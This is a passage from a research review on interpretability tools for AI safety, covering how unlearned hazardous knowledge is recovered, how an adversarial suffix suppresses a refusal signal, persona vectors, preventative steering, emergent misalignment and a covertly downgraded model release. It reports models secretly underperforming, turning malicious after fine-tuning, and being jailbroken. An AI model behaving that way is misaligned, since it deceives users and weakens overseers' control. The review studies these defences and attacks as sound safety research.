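Researchers tested indirectly whether unlearning removes knowledge by dividing the facts a model was supposed to forget into two groups that shared as little information as possible. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other. If the model answered questions about the second group correctly, the answers had presumably still been in its weights after unlearning. For RMU and the two other methods they tried, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

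The 88% is a ratio of whole scores, while the note's 71% is the share recovered of the gap between the original and unlearned scores, so the two are not directly comparable. With the invented scores of 60 before unlearning and 30 after, an RMU model would be at 50% on the first measure before any recovery attempt. Reaching 88% would mean a score of about 53, which recovers 76% of the gap.

Feng, Xu and colleagues argued in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that many such tests can mislead in either direction. For example, a test may teach the model the information it is supposed to detect. When they fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about some fictitious authors, its accuracy also rose on questions about other fictitious authors, whom it could not have known about. Deeb and Roger had tried to prevent this by filtering out related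 questions, but the result shows how easily seemingly independent sets of facts can share clues.

Measured accuracy also depends on the format of the answers. With an optimized adversarial prefix in front of each question, an RMU model chose the correct letter on 53.9% of the WMDP biology questions. When Feng and colleagues checked the model's written answers, accuracy was only 26.3%, about the same as guessing. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a benchmark of twelve methods, Pal (2025) warns of the opposite error, that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked because it ignores what models generate.

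The first criticism hardly affects Arditi and Chughtai's result. They did no further training and added no text to the questions, and one average direction per domain is very unlikely to contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. The second criticism is more serious, because they measured recovery with a multiple-choice test and noticed that the model's written answers differed from the original model's.

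RMU has done better in tests that use only prompts. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods with rephrased questions, translations and irrelevant filler text. One kind of filler raised biology accuracy to 57.3% in a model unlearned with another method, ELM, but none of the prompts significantly changed RMU's accuracy. Their probes of the RMU model also found no sign of the removed knowledge.

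Yet only 40% of the RMU model's answers were in the right format, a single letter, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored all other answers at 25%, the accuracy of guessing, which brought overall accuracy down to about 30%. They took the higher accuracy on correctly formatted answers as support for the view that RMU suppresses output without fully removing knowledge. The model may instead have used the right format mainly when a question triggered little junk.

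In a short 2026 project, a researcher compared six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 73.2 on the biology test. The researcher repeated the note's ablation and separately fine-tuned each version on school mathematics problems, which were unlikely to teach it biology. ILU-RMU is a variant of RMU. GradDiff and the two NPO methods train a model to make hazardous text less likely, and IDK-AP trains it to answer that it does not know.

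| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After ablation | After fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 69.5 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 57.8 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 49.3 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 | 40.4 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | no confirmed recovery | 54.1 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | no confirmed recovery | 44.3 |

For RMU, ablation recovered 57% of the gap, somewhat less than in Arditi and Chughtai's model, while ablating random directions had no significant effect. Fine-tuning on mathematics recovered about 92%, so most of the knowledge that ablation failed to recover was apparently still in the weights too. The results for some other methods are harder to interpret. The NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, and GradDiff's MMLU score rose by 30 points during fine-tuning, so its biology score may have risen because the model improved overall.

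The comparison also tested whether unlearning was just a form of refusal. Only the ILU-RMU model had a clean refusal direction. Ablating it reduced refusals from 98% to 0% but did not raise the biology score, so unlearning and refusal appear to be separate safeguards, in that model at least.

The researcher then read a small sample of the answers that had become correct after the junk ablation. For RMU, the accompanying text supported the chosen answer in only 40% of cases. Some of this incoherence was there before the ablation, since the text supported the answer only 63% of the time even on questions the RMU model had answered correctly all along. A recovered test score therefore probably overstates how much usable knowledge ablation restores.

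## Can the same directions be used to make models safer?

Removing a direction can disable refusal or restore some of the knowledge that RMU suppresses. Developers can also use directions defensively, by reading them to detect problems or by changing activations to prevent them. Arditi has worked on both, first with the refusal direction and later with directions for character traits.

### Detecting harmful requests

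The case for detection starts with Arditi and colleagues' study of an adversarial suffix that got past refusals in Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. They ran each of 128 harmful requests as written, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The activations at the last token of the prompt normally pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and random strings hardly changed this. The adversarial suffix lowered this refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests. The attention heads that contributed most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

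However, the refusal direction stayed strong over the harmful words, because a suffix cannot change the activations of the tokens before it. Arditi therefore suggested that a monitor should check many token positions, not just the last one.

An attacker could still reword the request, which would also change the activations over the request. A monitor that checks more positions also has more chances to raise a false alarm. Arditi and his co-authors acknowledged that the evidence is limited, since it comes from one suffix in one model.

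### Persona vectors

A refusal monitor covers one behaviour. *Persona vectors* (2025), led by Runjin Chen and Arditi, extended the approach to character traits. Its automated method needs only a trait's name and a description in ordinary language, from which it generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, such as malicious and harmless answers to the same questions. It then computes a difference-in-means vector from the model's responses, whereas the refusal direction came from users' requests.

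The team focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information), and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding a trait's vector to the activations brought out the trait, so the vectors influence the trait rather than just correlate with it.

*Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's own account of the work, describes a test of monitoring. The researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, then measured the model's activations before it began to answer. The component along the persona vector predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, which would give a developer time to intervene. However, the prompts in this test asked for the trait more or less openly, and a useful monitor also has to catch shifts that nobody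 requested.

### Steering after training and during it

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways the developer did not intend. Models trained on one of the team's datasets, which contained wrong answers to school math problems, became more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. The team first tried subtracting the persona vector whenever the fine-tuned model wrote an answer. This reversed the change in character but lowered the model's MMLU score.

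Chen and colleagues' second remedy, preventative steering, adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. They compare this to a vaccine. Fitting the bad data requires a shift towards the trait, so if the developer supplies that shift, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's activations start with a component of 0 along a trait's direction, and that fitting the training data requires a component of 5. Ordinary training moves the model to 5. If the developer adds a vector of size 5 along that direction throughout training, the weights need not change, and the model is still at 0 when the developer removes the vector. If the developer adds 8, training has to offset the extra 3, so the model ends at −3, with less of the trait than it started with.

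In the team's experiments, preventative steering limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU. Arditi's follow-up post, *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, applied it to a more ordinary problem, teaching a model new facts. Nothing in the model's earlier training supports either a recent fact or a made-up one, so fine-tuning on new facts could also teach the model to assert things it has no basis for.

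The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1,000 facts from after December 2023, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Both steering conditions below used just enough steering to return hallucination to its original level.

| Condition | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then steering against hallucination | 37% |
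| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering was clearly better than steering afterwards. The post describes its side effects as minor, though the model lost about one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have answered correctly. The post also reports tests on data that does not encourage bad traits, such as correct medical answers. On that data, preventative steering barely affected MMLU and reduced sycophancy and hallucination from modest starting levels to about zero, much as adding 8 does in the invented example.

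### How well does the vaccine explanation hold up?

MMLU measures knowledge a model already had, so it can't show whether preventative steering also stops the model from learning useful things from the same data. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shifting the Gradient* by rewriting a dataset of evil responses in capital letters. A selective defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without learning to be evil. At a moderate strength, preventative steering cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5 out of 100, but it also cut the share of capital letters from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the evil and the capitals.

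They also examined why the method works. At each training step, one can calculate the direction in which training would move the activations to predict the data better. This direction pointed towards the evil vector without a defence, but reversed when the researchers added the vector. By the end of training, the defended model's own activations had a smaller component along the vector than the original model's.

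The vaccine explanation implies that the added vector makes the bad data easier to predict, since it supplies what the data requires. Grant and colleagues found this only at low strengths. At the strength they mainly used, the prediction error was higher than with no vector (3.97 versus 3.70). A random vector of the same length raised the error by nearly as much but gave almost no protection. The explanation therefore seems right at low strengths, while at higher strengths much of the benefit comes from the pushback.

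The pushback is only part of the explanation. When the researchers deleted the part of the push that lay along the evil vector, an undefended model still became evil, scoring 89.6, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. The same deletion weakened preventative steering but did not eliminate its effect. A model can apparently acquire the trait through changes that this single direction does not capture.

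Results also varied by trait. On Qwen2.5-7B, preventative steering lowered hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0, and on a smaller Qwen3 model it had almost no effect. Arditi's post reported a return to the original level, but that experiment steered every layer and trained on true facts. Grant and colleagues steered one layer and trained on responses that displayed hallucination. The two results are compatible, but success with new facts is little evidence of how well the method works on data that actively trains a model to make things up.

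### Finding the bad data before training

A developer who knows which examples will cause trouble can remove them instead. Chen and colleagues estimated this with a quantity they called the projection difference. For each training example, it compares the supplied response with the response the model would have written itself:

projection difference = v̂·(activation on the training response) − v̂·(activation on the model's own response)

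Here v̂ is the persona vector divided by its length. A large positive value means the example pulls the model towards the trait. The measure's average over a dataset predicted how strongly a model would show the trait after training on that dataset.

The team also tried the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained models on the samples with the highest values, the samples with the lowest values, and random samples. Training on the high-value samples produced more of the trait than training on random ones, and training on the low-value samples usually produced less. This held even after another language model had filtered out the samples that openly displayed the trait, so the measure detected something the filter missed. Anthropic reports that requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and that answers to vague questions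 encouraged hallucination. This may be the easiest use of persona vectors to adopt, because it doesn't change the model's activations and a person can check the samples it flags.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. Arditi investigated it in May 2025, during his Anthropic fellowship, and published the results that September in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*.

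Arditi trained sparse autoencoders, each with 131,072 features, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He then fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and calculated how this changed their average activations at the point just before they began to answer. He compared this change with every feature's direction to find the 200 features that had shifted most. From these he selected ten per model, based on automatic descriptions of what activated each feature, tests of how steering with it affected the model, and his own inspection. They included features for fictional villains, psychological manipulation and sarcasm.

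To test whether these features contributed to the misbehaviour, he ablated all ten at a single layer (11 in Llama and 15 in Qwen). Each model answered eight open-ended questions 64 times, and another model graded the answers. Misalignment fell substantially and the answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained. Arditi concluded that the features play a significant role but "do not capture the full story". Ablating ten random features in the same way would help show how much of the drop depended on these particular features.

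Arditi was puzzled that, in Llama, many of the same features also grew stronger after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. He guessed, with "extremely low confidence", that chat training heavily suppresses these features and that any further fine-tuning weakens that suppression slightly. If so, a monitor that tracked increases in these features would sometimes flag harmless training. When a reader asked whether chance affected which features were selected, Arditi repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. The selection was fairly stable, with all ten Llama features and five of the ten Qwen features among the top 200 each time.

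Arditi had stopped the project when he learned of similar work at OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found several such features in GPT-4o. One, for a toxic persona, controlled the misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. They also found a simpler way to restore good behaviour, which was to train the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

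OpenAI's 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked instead at the features that had weakened. The feature that weakened most was especially active at the start of the assistant's turn. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with almost no incoherent answers. Training on bad advice thus seems to both activate harmful personas and suppress the helpful one. This may be one reason ablating only the harmful features left some misalignment in Arditi's experiment.

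*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) includes the kind of control that Arditi's test needed. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction left them near 22%. Ablating a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not help either. The directions from four kinds of harmful data overlapped only partly, so a monitor built from one kind of misbehaviour could miss another.

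They also tried steering a smaller model away from the direction during training, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. The increase appeared in all three training runs, while random directions caused no increase. This fits the invented example. If the developer subtracts 3 during training, the weights must learn a component of 8 to fit the data, and the model is left at 8 when the subtraction stops. Anyone using these vectors in training therefore has to get the sign right, and the intuitive choice of steering away from the trait was wrong here.

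### Keeping a model in character

To use persona vectors, a developer has to name the unwanted trait in advance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a direction that marks the model's normal persona. Arditi was not an author, but the work used similar methods and shared a senior author, Jack Lindsey, with the persona vectors paper. The team prompted three open-weight models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all characters from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

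In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks. They drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, and responses far from the Assistant end were more often harmful. Lu and colleagues concluded that training "only loosely tethers" models to their usual persona.

Their remedy, activation capping, is milder than ablation or constant steering. It leaves an activation alone unless its component along the axis, â, falls below the normal range. If τ is the bottom of that range, capping then restores the component to τ:

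x' = x + (τ − â·x)â

Anthropic reports that capping roughly halved harmful responses to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona, while preserving the model's scores on capability tests. Capping has side effects mostly when something has already gone wrong, whereas constant steering has them on every answer. But about half of the harmful responses remained, so capping would have to work alongside other safeguards.

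### Where persona steering fails

The first experiments covered only a handful of traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, July 2026) tested 53 in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A trait counted as steerable if the model normally showed little of it but showed more under steering. By this definition, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the others were already strong and hardly changed, including all nine related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented. Steering had the largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles.

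Adding vectors together to control several traits at once was unreliable. Of 171 pairs of traits in Qwen3-8B, 64 worked together. In 67, one trait dominated. The other 40 were all pairs of steerable traits, but both traits became much weaker than when steered alone.

The evil vector posed a more basic difficulty, because the automated method needs examples of the trait and gpt-oss-20b refused to produce them. The researchers had to take the vector from a less restrained version of the model, though it still had an effect in the original. Good safety training can thus make it harder to build a monitor to check on that training. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more informative as a probe of how a model behaves than as a set of controls. Their study did not compare the vectors with random ones, and gpt-oss-20b graded its own answers, so the exact counts deserve less weight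 than the general pattern.

### Claude Fable 5

Steering came to wider public attention in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The company openly passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. For requests about frontier model development, it described a covert safeguard under which Fable would answer the request itself, but less effectively. The first published version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) listed the possible methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", and Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The wording shows that Anthropic considered steering ready for use on customers, but does not establish that it used steering.

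Arditi responded the next day with *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. He first set out the best case he could find for the policy. Anthropic feared speeding up rivals with weaker safeguards, and its terms of service restrain only companies that choose to obey them. Secrecy might also make the safeguard harder to defeat, because many automated jailbreaks improve by trial and error, and an attacker learns much less from a slightly worse answer than from an open refusal. He then wondered why, if secrecy had this advantage, Anthropic had not used the same approach for cyberattacks, which seemed more serious.

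His main objection was that users could no longer see or report mistakes. Anthropic's filters had often flagged harmless requests, and complaints had helped the company improve the filters. Much safety research closely resembles frontier development, and none of the friends he asked could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. He also worried that a few people at one company were deciding what everyone else could use AI for, and that the policy would help leading companies keep their lead.

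He then compared a model that quietly underperforms on its developer's orders to a scheming AI, which appears cooperative while secretly pursuing other goals. The two look much the same to the user, but in the first case the developer still controls the model. He argued that as methods such as steering improve, the central question may become "whether the lab is aligned with humanity". He did not accuse Anthropic of being misaligned in that sense, but he thought it had set a dangerous precedent.

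Anthropic reversed the policy late on the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Requests about frontier development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). A commenter on Arditi's post noted that the visible version would flag many more harmless requests, at least at first. Another commenter had a request downgraded while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. They said that the answer was good and that they couldn't have known about the downgrade without the notice.
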